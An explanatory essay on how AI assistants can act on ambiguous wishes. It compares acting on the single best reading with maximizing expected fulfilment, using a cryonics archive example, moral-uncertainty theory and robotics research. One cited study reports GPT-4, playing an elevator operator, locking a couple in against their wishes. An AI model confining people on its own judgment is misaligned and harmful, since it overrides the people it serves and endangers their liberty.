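# Acting on several readings of a person's wishes instead of choosing one

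## What an assistant must decide when a wish has several readings

An instruction is ambiguous when it fits more than one reading of what the speaker wants. Executors and doctors have always had to deal with such instructions, and AI assistants acting for people now do too. The usual approach is to act on the most likely reading. The alternative is to look for an action that does well across several readings, taking into account how probable each one is and how much is at stake if it is right.

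Sometimes the wording itself is ambiguous. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant on questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has. The answer depends on whether the question is about the men's team or the women's. The training questions had 2.41 interpretations on average.

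In other cases, the words seem clear until something happens that nobody foresaw. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 play an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. After learning of a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, the model met a couple who insisted on going to the lobby. It shut the doors and locked them in, but later let them out, reasoning that more confinement risked doing more harm than good. The law's wording leaves open how to weigh the danger of infection against the harm of confinement. As He and colleagues describe it, the model resolved this ambiguity implicitly by selecting one of several plausible interpretations.

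A wrong guess about what a person wants can do harm. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, its published rules for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. It advises the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, likewise tells Claude to look for the "most plausible interpretation" of a request and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. But asking does not help when the person can no longer answer, and doing nothing is not neutral, since leaving things as they are may be what the person wanted to prevent.

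### Ana's archive

In an invented case, Ana told her assistant, "When I die, delete my private archive." She has since been declared legally dead, and a cryonics company is keeping her body at a very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive her. Nobody can ask her what she meant, so the assistant has to decide whether the time to delete the archive has come.

A reading is one plausible account of what a person's instruction asks for. On reading A, the word "die" covers Ana's present state, so she is dead and the archive should be removed. On reading B, she is not yet dead, so the instruction has not taken effect and the archive should be kept.

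Both readings have some basis in real disputes about death. The philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes describe the puzzle in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024). The law has to count cryonics patients as dead, because otherwise preserving them would be murder in most places. But the American model statute on death defines it as the irreversible cessation of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. If medicine one day revives a patient, the cessation was reversible, and it seems she never died.

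*Information-Theoretic Death*, a page on the website of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, strengthens the case for reading B. By its definition, a person is not dead as long as someone could in principle recover her memory and personality, even if a doctor or court has declared her dead. Someone who is cremated after a heart attack is dead in this sense, but someone who is cryopreserved may not be. The choice of criterion also matters well beyond archives. The journal article *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* (2023) applies the information-theoretic criterion to the case of a man named Donaldson and classes it as "cryocide" but not as euthanasia. Reading A has philosophical support too. Buben and Stokes report David Hershenov's proposal to accept that a person can die and later come back. Someone who holds that view can adopt reading A and still think Ana might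 return.

The assistant gives each reading a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Berant and colleagues describe an ambiguous question in the same way, as a list of interpretations, each with a probability. Suppose that reading A gets 0.6 and reading B gets 0.4. The 0.4 is the probability that Ana meant B, not the chance that she will wake up. Someone could agree with Buben and Stokes that revival is extremely unlikely and still suspect that by "die" Ana meant something more final than what has happened to her.

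A fulfilment score measures how well an action carries out the wish if a given reading is correct. It takes the reading for granted; any doubt about the reading belongs in the weight. With scores from 0 to 10, Ana's assistant has these options:

| Action | Score on reading A (weight 0.6) | Score on reading B (weight 0.4) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Leave it as it is | 0 | 10 | 4 |
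| Encrypt it with a key only Ana can use | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Delete a random half | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Encrypting the archive gets 7 on reading A. The files still exist, but nobody but Ana can read them, which was presumably most of the point of deleting them. It gets 8 on reading B because Ana keeps everything, though the assistant has altered something it had not yet been told to touch. Both scores are for what the encryption does now. The assistant keeps no copy of the key and makes no later decision about the archive.

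Under the best-reading rule, the assistant follows the reading with the highest weight and ignores the others. Here that is reading A, so the assistant deletes. Weighing both readings instead means comparing expected fulfilment, which is the sum, over all readings, of weight times fulfilment score. Encrypting scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 and deleting scores 6, so this method favours encrypting, even though encrypting is not the best option under either reading.

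A hedge is an action chosen because it does fairly well on several readings, even if it is best on none. Deleting a random half looks similar but is a blended action, one made by mixing what the readings recommend without checking how the mixture scores on each. Deleting half does worse than encrypting on both readings, so it is the worse choice however the readings are weighted.

The result holds for a range of weights around 0.6. If w is the weight of reading A, deleting has an expected fulfilment of 10w, leaving the archive alone has 10(1 − w), and encrypting has 7w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − w. Encrypting beats leaving the archive alone when w is above 2/9 (about 0.22) and beats deleting when w is below 8/11 (about 0.73). The two rules differ only between these values, where the best-reading rule switches from keeping everything to deleting everything as w passes 0.5.

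The scores matter more. If encrypting had scored only 5 on each reading, deleting would have won at the original weights. Adding the scores also means assuming that a point on reading A is worth as much as a point on reading B, which is one of the main things in dispute.

### When nobody knows, and when there is nothing to know

A pair of weights can obscure the difference between two situations. In one, Ana had a definite meaning in mind but left no record of it. She may, for example, have thought about cryonics when she gave the instruction and used "die" to mean whatever a doctor would certify as death. There is then a fact about what she meant, but the assistant is uncertain of it, and evidence such as a diary could resolve that uncertainty.

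Or perhaps she never thought about cryonics, and nothing in her words, habits or beliefs determines how "die" applies to a body in liquid nitrogen. This is a case of indeterminacy, where there is no fact about which reading is correct, so even finding her diary would not help.

In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams (2013) writes, "Sometimes, the facts run out." A person can look at a patch of colour between red and orange in perfect light, know everything about it, and still find no answer to whether it is red. Williams illustrates how this affects action with an imaginary machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man named Alpha goes in and a man named Omega comes out. Alpha cares only about himself, and before he goes in he can pay a small sum so that Omega will receive a large one.

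In one version of the machine, Alpha has a 50 per cent chance of passing through unharmed; otherwise the machine destroys him and Omega is somebody else. Williams supposes that paying is worth +100 to Alpha if he survives and −100 if he does not, while refusing is worth +10 and −90. Paying has an expected value of 0 and refusing has one of −40, so Alpha should pay. In the other version, it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The payoffs are the same, but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by.

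The same difficulty affects the 0.6 in Ana's case. If she meant something definite, 0.6 can be the assistant's confidence that she meant reading A. Otherwise, there is no fact about which reading she meant for the assistant to be confident about. Williams uses "sharpenings", which are ways of assigning true and false to vague claims when the facts don't settle which assignment is correct. A claim is indeterminate when it is true on some sharpenings and false on others, and its degree of truth is the proportion on which it is true. The 0.6 could then be the proportion of acceptable ways of making "die" precise on which Ana is dead. But such a proportion is not obviously a chance, and multiplying by it as if it were one needs a separate argument.

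Indeterminacy can also remain after the meaning of the words is settled. Suppose we knew that Ana meant "dead beyond any revival that will ever happen". Buben and Stokes point out that if the future is already fixed, there is a fact today about whether a cryonics patient is alive, but people cannot know it yet. If the future is open, the patient seems to be neither alive nor dead for now, so the assistant would have no answer about whether the instruction's condition has been met.

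### Where the method comes from

Philosophers developed the arithmetic for a different problem, how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows exactly what the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

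MacAskill and colleagues represent Alice's confidence in each moral theory by a credence, which can be a number between 0 and 1. Each of her options also has a choiceworthiness under each theory, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), who favour a rival approach, explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the expected choiceworthiness of an action is the average of its choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means picking the option with the highest average. If we replace theories with readings, credences with weights and choiceworthiness with fulfilment scores, the average becomes expected fulfilment.

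Theologians quarreled over the underlying question in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits held, for instance, that one may act if the principle allowing the action is at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Interest revived towards the end of the twentieth century and grew after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* came out in 2000.

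An action like encrypting the archive also has a well-known modern precedent in a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of +100 to a full cure, +90 to a partial one and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then have an expected value of 0 each, and drug A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would do better.

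Jill's doubt concerns an ordinary fact about drugs. Supporters of MEC treat doubt about morality the same way, and the archive example extends this treatment to doubt about what someone meant. Doubt about a wish differs from moral doubt in two ways. First, the person may never have finished making up her mind, so there may be no fact about which reading is right. This worry is less pressing in the moral case for anyone who believes that one moral theory is true. Second, the assistant can often ask the person what she meant, which has no equivalent in the moral case.

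### Five positions

There are five main views on what an assistant should do when a wish has several readings. The first four have counterparts in philosophy, and the fifth comes from work on AI assistants.

1. The assistant should act on the single best reading, much as the rule that Lockhart named "My Favorite Theory" tells a morally uncertain person to follow the theory she finds most credible.
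2. It should choose the action with the highest expected fulfilment, by analogy with MEC, which MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, defend for cases in which it is possible to apply it.
3. It should give each reading an influence in proportion to its weight, as Kaczmarek and colleagues propose for moral theories, which they imagine bargaining with one another through representatives.
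4. Where there is no fact about what the person meant, it should settle on one admissible reading arbitrarily and act on that without compromise, a position that draws on Williams.
5. It should ask the person or answer several readings at once, and guess only when the cost of doing either is too high, which is the policy that Berant and colleagues train an assistant to follow.

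## The case for acting on the single best reading

Under the best-reading rule, Ana's assistant deletes her archive because it thinks she probably meant "die" to cover her present state. Some assistive robots similarly predict one goal for a person before helping.

The rule's counterpart in the debate about moral uncertainty is My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already live this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires, although they are not certain it is true.

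### What speaks for the rule

If Ana had a definite meaning in mind, only one of the two readings is correct. Deleting the archive then has a 0.6 chance of being exactly what she asked for, while encrypting it has no chance, because she didn't ask for encryption on either reading.

The rule also makes decisions easy to explain. If Ana's sister asks why the archive is gone, the assistant can tell her that Ana wanted it deleted when she died. The sister can challenge this by arguing that Ana meant something else. If the assistant had encrypted the archive instead, it would have to defend two weights and several scores that it had estimated itself, and the sister would have no obvious way to check them.

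The rule appeals to philosophers mainly because it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. Gustafsson likens the problem to exchanging currencies. Having some confidence in two moral theories doesn't commit someone to any exchange rate between their units of value, and the theories rarely supply one. Ana's assistant would need such a rate to weigh lost privacy on reading A against lost records on reading B. Under the best-reading rule, it only has to know which reading is more likely and which action is best on that reading.

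For the same reason, an improbable reading cannot determine the choice under the best-reading rule, however high its scores. Suppose there is a reading with a weight of 0.001 on which keeping the archive scores a million. That reading alone would add 1,000 to the expected fulfilment of keeping it, a hundred times the most that deleting could score on reading A.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) adds that the rule gives consistent choices over time. It argues that the rule's main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way of comparing theories or are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump. In a money pump, someone accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up worse off than when they started.

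### What happens when the stakes are unequal

Now suppose the weights are 0.51 for reading A and 0.49 for reading B, and the archive holds little except old holiday photographs. If reading A is correct, deleting the photographs scores 10, and leaving them alone is a minor failure that scores 9. If reading B is correct, leaving them alone scores 10, and deleting them scores 0 because it destroys something Ana wanted to come back to. Deleting has an expected fulfilment of 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, and leaving them alone has 0.51 × 9 + 0.49 × 10 = 9.49. The best-reading rule still requires deletion, and would even if leaving the photographs alone scored 9.99 on reading A.

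MacAskill and colleagues make the same objection using the example of a person who is 51 per cent confident that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent harm, and 49 per cent confident that it is much worse. The person could seriously harm many people to spare another group slightly greater harm. Holding back is slightly wrong on the more probable view, but going ahead is gravely wrong on the other. My Favourite Theory implies that the person should go ahead, which MacAskill and colleagues consider reckless.

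MacAskill and colleagues' other example is closer to the encrypted archive. Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third. If they are right, any rule that only selects options some theory ranks first is incorrect. The best-reading rule is one of these, so it could not choose encryption, whatever weights the readings had.

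Defenders reply that critics who raise these objections assume what they need to prove. Saying that more is at stake on reading B requires comparing a loss on B with a loss on A. If there is no sensible way to do that, Gustafsson writes, the objection "can't get off the ground". This reply is consistent but hard to accept in the case of the photographs, because it means denying that wrongly destroying them would be a worse mistake than wrongly keeping them.

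Gustafsson, who had defended My Favourite Theory with Torpman in 2014, later found an objection that does not require any such comparison. Ana's archive can illustrate it, with the scores from the original table. Suppose the two readings start at 0.5 each, and the assistant is about to open Ana's diary, which is equally likely to support either reading. The diary will raise the reading it supports to 0.6 and lower the other to 0.4. Under the best-reading rule, the assistant will delete the archive if the diary supports reading A and leave it alone if the diary supports reading B.

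If reading A is correct, there is a 0.6 chance that the diary will point to A, in which case the assistant deletes the archive and scores 10. There is a 0.4 chance that the assistant will wrongly keep everything because of the diary and score 0. The rule therefore averages 6, whereas encrypting the archive regardless of what the diary contains would score 7. If reading B is correct, the rule again averages 6, and encrypting scores 8.

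So the assistant can tell before opening the diary that the rule will do worse on average than encrypting, whichever reading is correct. This only requires comparing 6 with 7 on A and 6 with 8 on B, so nobody has to compare a point on A with a point on B. Gustafsson's example has two moral theories and two options at each choice, but the reasoning is the same. He concludes that we should reject My Favourite Theory.

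The result depends on the diary being weak evidence. If the diary raised the probability of one reading above 0.8, following that reading would beat encrypting on both readings. But weak evidence is common when a wish is ambiguous.

A defender might suggest applying the rule once, to whole plans, before anyone opens the diary, and then sticking to the chosen plan. Gustafsson rejects this because it would mean ignoring later evidence, and he sees no reason to privilege one moment over all the others. A defender could also say that only the decision made after reading the diary matters. That may be fair for a single executor with a single will. But a company that writes a rule for its assistants has to choose it before seeing anyone's diary, and it can foresee that this rule will do worse on average.

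Gustafsson still suspects that comparisons between moral theories are arbitrary. But anyone who picks an exchange rate between theories and keeps to it will never follow a plan that is worse on every theory, so maximizing expected moral value "might still be our best approach to moral uncertainty", even though its advice is partly arbitrary.

### How to count the readings

The best-reading rule also depends on how finely the assistant divides the readings. Reading A, death in the ordinary sense, has a weight of 0.6, but it can be split in two. On reading A1, "die" means that a doctor has certified the death. On reading A2, it means that the law treats the person as dead. These differ when a court declares a missing person dead without a body, but in Ana's case both conditions hold and both readings call for deletion. If each gets a weight of 0.3, reading B has the highest weight at 0.4, and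 the assistant keeps the archive, even though nothing about Ana or the evidence has changed. The split doesn't change the expected fulfilment from deletion, which is still 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.

MacAskill and colleagues think the deepest problem for My Favourite Theory is that its verdict depends on how theories are divided. In their example, Sophie has 60 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which she should kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and has 30 per cent confidence in each. She should still kill according to both, but her favourite theory is now the one that forbids it.

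Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a principle for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain they will never face a situation in which the theories give different instructions. This works well for Ana's archive if the assistant will only ever have to decide whether to delete it, because A1 and A2 agree on that decision and so count as one reading with a weight of 0.6. It works less well for a standing instruction that the assistant must apply to many people or over many years, because A1 and A2 may eventually disagree.

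It also leads to strange results when a view has many versions. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She does not know exactly how much more, so her confidence is spread over 98 versions at 1 per cent each. The versions differ only in rare cases, but under the counting principle that makes them separate theories. Utilitarianism, at 2 per cent, becomes her favourite, so she has to follow it even when it conflicts with all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

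Gustafsson thinks that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that the 98 versions obviously belong together. If so, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The other is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. Gustafsson objects that this rule can produce cycles, as majority voting can. Suppose three equally likely readings rank three actions in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two readings rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. An assistant that compared the actions in pairs could keep switching for ever.

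MacAskill and colleagues deny relying on the principle that one should avoid what is almost certainly wrong. They could not consistently rely on it, because maximizing expected choiceworthiness sometimes recommends an option that is almost certainly wrong when the alternative risks something much worse.

Gustafsson also suggests that a view with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight prioritarians give to the worse off, may deserve to be at a disadvantage, because arbitrariness counts against a moral theory. That argument does not carry over to wishes, because people often mean something imprecise. Reading A can be made precise in many ways, but that is no evidence that Ana meant reading B.

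For an assistant, the best fix is probably to add up the weights of all the readings that recommend the same action. Deletion then has a weight of 0.6 again, however finely the assistant divides reading A. This is My Favourite Option applied to readings, and it has the same problem of circles. It also ignores the stakes, so an assistant following it would still delete the photographs if deletion had a weight of 0.51.

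The simple rule also has no good way to handle ties, though this fault is smaller and easier to fix. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who is evenly split between a view that permits abortion and a radical view that permits sabotaging abortion clinics. If he may follow either, he could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore require him to stay with the view he has not most recently violated.

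The simple rule also ignores less likely readings when the most likely one ranks the options equally. If reading A allowed deletion at any time this year and waiting was better on reading B, the rule would let the assistant delete today, even though waiting would lose nothing on reading A. Gustafsson and Torpman fix this by using the next most credible theory to break ties.

### Demanding more certainty when more is at stake

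A legal argument suggests how an interpreter can consider the stakes and still look for the single best reading. American courts say they must follow a statute when its meaning is clear, but they find statutes unclear more often when the stakes are high. Critics see this as an excuse for judges to reach the results they want. Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, argues that it can be rational. Calling a text clear is roughly claiming to know what it means, and people need stronger grounds for acting on a belief when a mistake would be more serious.

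His main illustration comes from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A man driving past a bank on a Friday sees long queues and considers coming back on Saturday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and found it open. If little depends on the deposit, it seems fine for him to say he knows the bank will be open and drive home. If a large cheque will bounce unless he deposits money before Monday, it seems right for him to say, on the same evidence, that he doesn't know, and to go in and make sure.

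In the same way, Doerfler argues, a court should be especially sure of what a statute means before striking it down as unconstitutional. But high stakes do not make every reading plausible. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a former friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover the case, partly because the serious consequences of the natural reading made the text ambiguous. Doerfler accepts the principle but thinks the Court misapplied it, because the law's definitions were precise and seemed to fit what the woman had done.

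Part of his support comes from how ordinary people supposedly use the words "know" and "clear". In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) found in survey experiments that the stakes did not change ordinary people's judgments of whether a text is clear. They also cite earlier studies in which stakes had little or no effect on whether people said that somebody knew something. These findings weaken the claim about language much more than the advice about action, since a person can call a text clear and still want to double-check before doing something irreversible.

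Doerfler's argument could support adding a threshold to the best-reading rule. The assistant would act on the likeliest reading only if its weight were high enough for the stakes, and would otherwise take the safest option. A weight of 0.51 would hardly justify permanently deleting the photographs, so the assistant would leave them where they are.

But something has to set the threshold. Let d be the points lost by deleting the archive if reading B is correct, and k the points lost by keeping it if reading A is correct. If those are the only two options, deleting has the higher expected fulfilment when the weight of reading A is above d/(d + k). In the original table, both losses are 10, so the threshold is 0.5, which gives the best-reading rule. With the photographs, d is 10 and k is 1, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Setting the threshold by the stakes in this way is the same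 as choosing the option with the highest expected fulfilment, and it requires the comparison between readings that the best-reading rule was supposed to avoid.

Doerfler's own account of playing it safe involves the same comparison. The man stops at the bank because an unnecessary wait is much less bad than a bounced cheque. When mistakes in either direction would be equally bad, Doerfler recommends acting on the best guess. If a bomb is in one of two buildings and a squad has time to secure only one, the squad should go to the likelier building, however slight the difference in likelihood. In *How Clear is “Clear”?* (2023), the test for legal rules that tell courts which way to err is whether one kind of mistake really is worse than the other, and by how much.

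A threshold therefore takes stakes into account, though it can do so less fully than expected fulfilment would. An assistant could have a fixed rule that it needs a weight of at least 0.9 before destroying anything, much as criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt without calculating the harm of each wrongful conviction. Whoever wrote the rule would have to judge that wrongful destruction is generally much worse than wrongful keeping, but the assistant would not have to score every reading. A reading with a weight of 0.001 also could not block a deletion, however high its stakes. The rule would still not cover encryption unless its author had included it among the safe options.

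## The case for weighing every reading by its probability and stakes

When the only options are deleting the archive and keeping it, a threshold that rises with the stakes gives the same answers as expected fulfilment. Supporters of expected fulfilment would drop the threshold and score every option directly, so that encryption can compete too. For an action *a* and readings *r*, with weights *w(r)* and fulfilment scores *F(a, r)*, the formula is:

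Expected fulfilment of *a* = Σ *w(r)* × *F(a, r)*

The Σ means adding up over all the readings. The formula behind maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) has the same form, with credences *c(T)* in place of weights and choiceworthiness *CW(a, T)* in place of fulfilment scores:

Expected choiceworthiness of *a* = Σ *c(T)* × *CW(a, T)*

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC only where the sum is meaningful, which requires that each theory determine how large one difference in choiceworthiness is relative to another, and that units be comparable across theories. The theories don't need a common zero. If Ana's assistant added 100 points to every score on reading B, each option would gain 0.4 × 100 = 40 points and encrypting would still come first. If it multiplied the scores on B by 100 instead, leaving the archive alone would come first, with 400 points against 324.2 for encrypting.

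### The analogy with ordinary risk

People weigh probabilities against stakes when they are unsure of ordinary facts, for example when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. The first argument for MEC is that moral uncertainty should be handled the same way. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that its defenders reason from expected utility theory: since it is the standard account of how to handle uncertainty about facts, MEC should be the standard account for uncertainty about morality. One defender, Christian Tarsney, calls it "inelegant and undermotivated" to treat the two differently when nothing forces us to.

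The argument is stronger for wishes than for morality. If Ana had a definite meaning in mind, then what she meant is an ordinary fact, and the assistant's doubt about it is like a doctor's doubt about which drug will work. The analogy supports the argument much less if her meaning was indeterminate.

Brian Weatherson, a critic of MEC, rejects this reasoning even for decisions about a person's own good. MacAskill and colleagues discuss his example of Bob, who can visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob won't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that appreciating beauty would benefit him anyway. Weatherson stipulates that the visit has no downside, but thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even though he gives up a small chance of a benefit. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit does have a downside, since Bob could spend the time on something he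 enjoys. If he instead had two equally long routes home, and one went past beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

MacAskill and colleagues' own examples have higher stakes. Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasure makes a life go well. He can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant, but his friendships and achievements would be fictional. MacAskill and colleagues think plugging in would be too risky, even if Charlie's view is correct. Rebecca is evenly split on whether a good life is one of pleasure or self-realization. She can choose a life of decadence, a life of seclusion and study, or a middle path in which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she should take the middle path. If Rebecca told an assistant to plan a good life for her, it would face the same choice, and if it followed the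 best-reading rule, it would pick one of the extremes.

### Actions that are best on no hypothesis

Rebecca's middle path is second best on both views. The other main argument for weighing every hypothesis comes from cases like this, in which the sensible action is certain not to be the best one. The standard example is Miners, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use to explain MEC's appeal. In it, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and they are equally likely to be in either. A rescuer can block one shaft against the rising water. Blocking the miners' shaft saves them all, but blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die.

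| Action | Survivors if the miners are in shaft A | Survivors if they are in shaft B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The rescuer knows that blocking neither shaft is a mistake in one sense, because blocking the correct shaft would save ten more people. But blocking either one would be reckless. Philosophers call this a Jackson case, after Frank Jackson, who devised the example of the physician Jill and her three drugs. In such a case, a person should choose an option they know is not the best, because any other choice would be unacceptably reckless.

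Suppose the evidence favours shaft A, with probability p. Blocking A saves 100p miners on average, which is more than the 90 saved by blocking neither shaft only if p is above 0.9. A rescuer who acted on the most likely hypothesis would block A at p = 0.51 and lose 49 miners on average instead of 10.

One argument for the best-reading rule is that encrypting the archive has no chance of being exactly what Ana asked for. Miners weakens this argument, because blocking neither shaft is the right choice even though it has no chance of being the best action. The right choice depends on how far each action might fall short and how likely it is to do so.

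Someone might object that a conscientious agent never deliberately does what it believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think people confuse this principle with a weaker one, that a conscientious agent never deliberately does something it believes to be wrong *rather than something it believes to be right*. The rescuer has no belief about which shaft is the right one to block, and so obeys the weaker principle. Ana's assistant can likewise say that it has no belief about what she meant when reading A has a weight of 0.6. It would be odd to say this at a weight of 0.95, but deleting then has the higher expected fulfilment anyway.

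Miners shows that a good rule must depend on stakes as well as probabilities. It does not show that the rule should multiply each probability by its stakes and add the results, because a rescuer who only wanted to avoid the worst outcome would also leave both shafts open. The reason for combining them that way comes from the analogy with ordinary risk.

### Three ways the analogy may fail

Kaczmarek and colleagues question that analogy on three grounds, though they do not consider any of them fatal to MEC.

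The first difficulty is the lack of a shared scale. A gambler can count every outcome in dollars, but moral theories may have no common unit. Some forms of deontology only sort actions into permitted and forbidden, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse, and it is unclear how to put both on one scale. Readings of a wish are often easier to compare because they concern the same person. Ana could have told the assistant whether she would rather risk her privacy or her records, although she didn't.

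Their next objection is that MEC selects the best gamble, when a morally uncertain person should perhaps look for the best compromise. MacAskill himself suggested in 2016 that moral uncertainty resembles finding a compromise among many people with competing preferences. That comparison is less convincing for wishes. If Ana meant reading A, nobody wanted reading B, and the assistant has no obligation to satisfy it. A compromise is then worth choosing only because it would probably give Ana a good part of what she wanted, which is what expected fulfilment measures. The case for compromise is stronger if Ana was torn between two wishes, or if several people wrote the instruction together and meant different things by it.

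Finally, MEC conflicts with the common habit of dividing money between causes. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60 per cent confidence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good if it pays for deworming pills for distant children as it would at a local soup kitchen. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory on which the soup kitchen does five times as much good. If she gives d per cent to deworming, her donation is worth 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness is therefore:

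0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This keeps rising with d, so Jane should give everything to deworming, for a total of 340. Splitting the money 60:40 would yield 308. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split it. Under MEC, splitting can be best if each charity does less good with each extra dollar, but the shares would match her credences only by coincidence.

Whether or not one shares their intuition about Jane, the example shows that weighing every reading doesn't have to mean giving something to each. A simple mixture of two actions has an expected score between theirs, so it can never beat both. Encrypting the archive wins because it isn't a mixture of deleting and keeping. Even a perfectly efficient mixture of those two would score only 5 on each reading, while encrypting scores 7 and 8.

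### Where the weights come from

An assistant has to work out the weight of each reading from what a person said and did, usually with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each reading's earlier weight by the probability that someone who meant that reading would have said and done those things. It then divides each result by the total, so that the new weights sum to 1.

Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each reading. It estimates that someone who meant reading A would have said "When I die" 30 per cent of the time, and that someone who meant reading B would have said it 20 per cent of the time, because she would more often have mentioned revival. Multiplying each starting probability by its estimate gives 0.15 and 0.10, and dividing these by their total of 0.25 gives the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant later discovers that Ana paid for fifty years of storage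 for the archive when she signed up for cryonics. If 10 per cent of people who meant A would have done that, and 30 per cent of people who meant B, the weights become one third and two thirds. The best-reading rule now switches from deleting everything to keeping everything. Encrypting still has the highest expected fulfilment, at about 7.7.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that applies this method to spoken instructions. CLIPS starts with a list of goals the person might have and treats them as equally likely. For each goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, allowing for some human error, and the commands the person might give to carry out that plan. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to express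 those commands in the words they actually used. CLIPS weights each goal by combining this estimate with the probability of the person's movements. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

CLIPS leaves its own past actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the person's goal needs no help.

One of the tests was a puzzle in which a simulated person tries to reach one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. In one problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. This is a hedge, because it helps the person whichever of those two gems they want.

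Across 30 such puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants. Of the help it chose, 97 per cent was correct, compared with 83 per cent for the humans. Assistants that took the instructions literally were correct 58 to 65 per cent of the time, and their plans were about one and a half times as long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test an assistant that gave each goal the same probability as CLIPS did but served only the most likely one, so their results are better evidence for careful inference about what people mean than for weighing every goal when choosing an action.

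The method also has trouble with open-ended wishes, because CLIPS has to go through every goal on its list, which is impractical when there are very many. Starting with equal weights brings back the problem of how to count readings. If the assistant lists two versions of reading A beside reading B and gives each a third, A starts with two thirds instead of a half. Expected fulfilment avoids this only if the assistant splits A's original weight between the two versions. And if Ana's meaning was indeterminate, there is no correct reading for Bayes' rule to estimate.

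### Robots that help before they know the goal

Roboticists had already compared serving one goal with serving all of them in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own. Robots usually predicted the person's goal and started helping once confidence in the prediction was high enough. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead had the robot minimize its expected cost over all possible goals. For each movement, the robot multiplied the cost of reaching each goal after that movement by the goal's probability, then added up the results. This is expected fulfilment with costs in place of scores.

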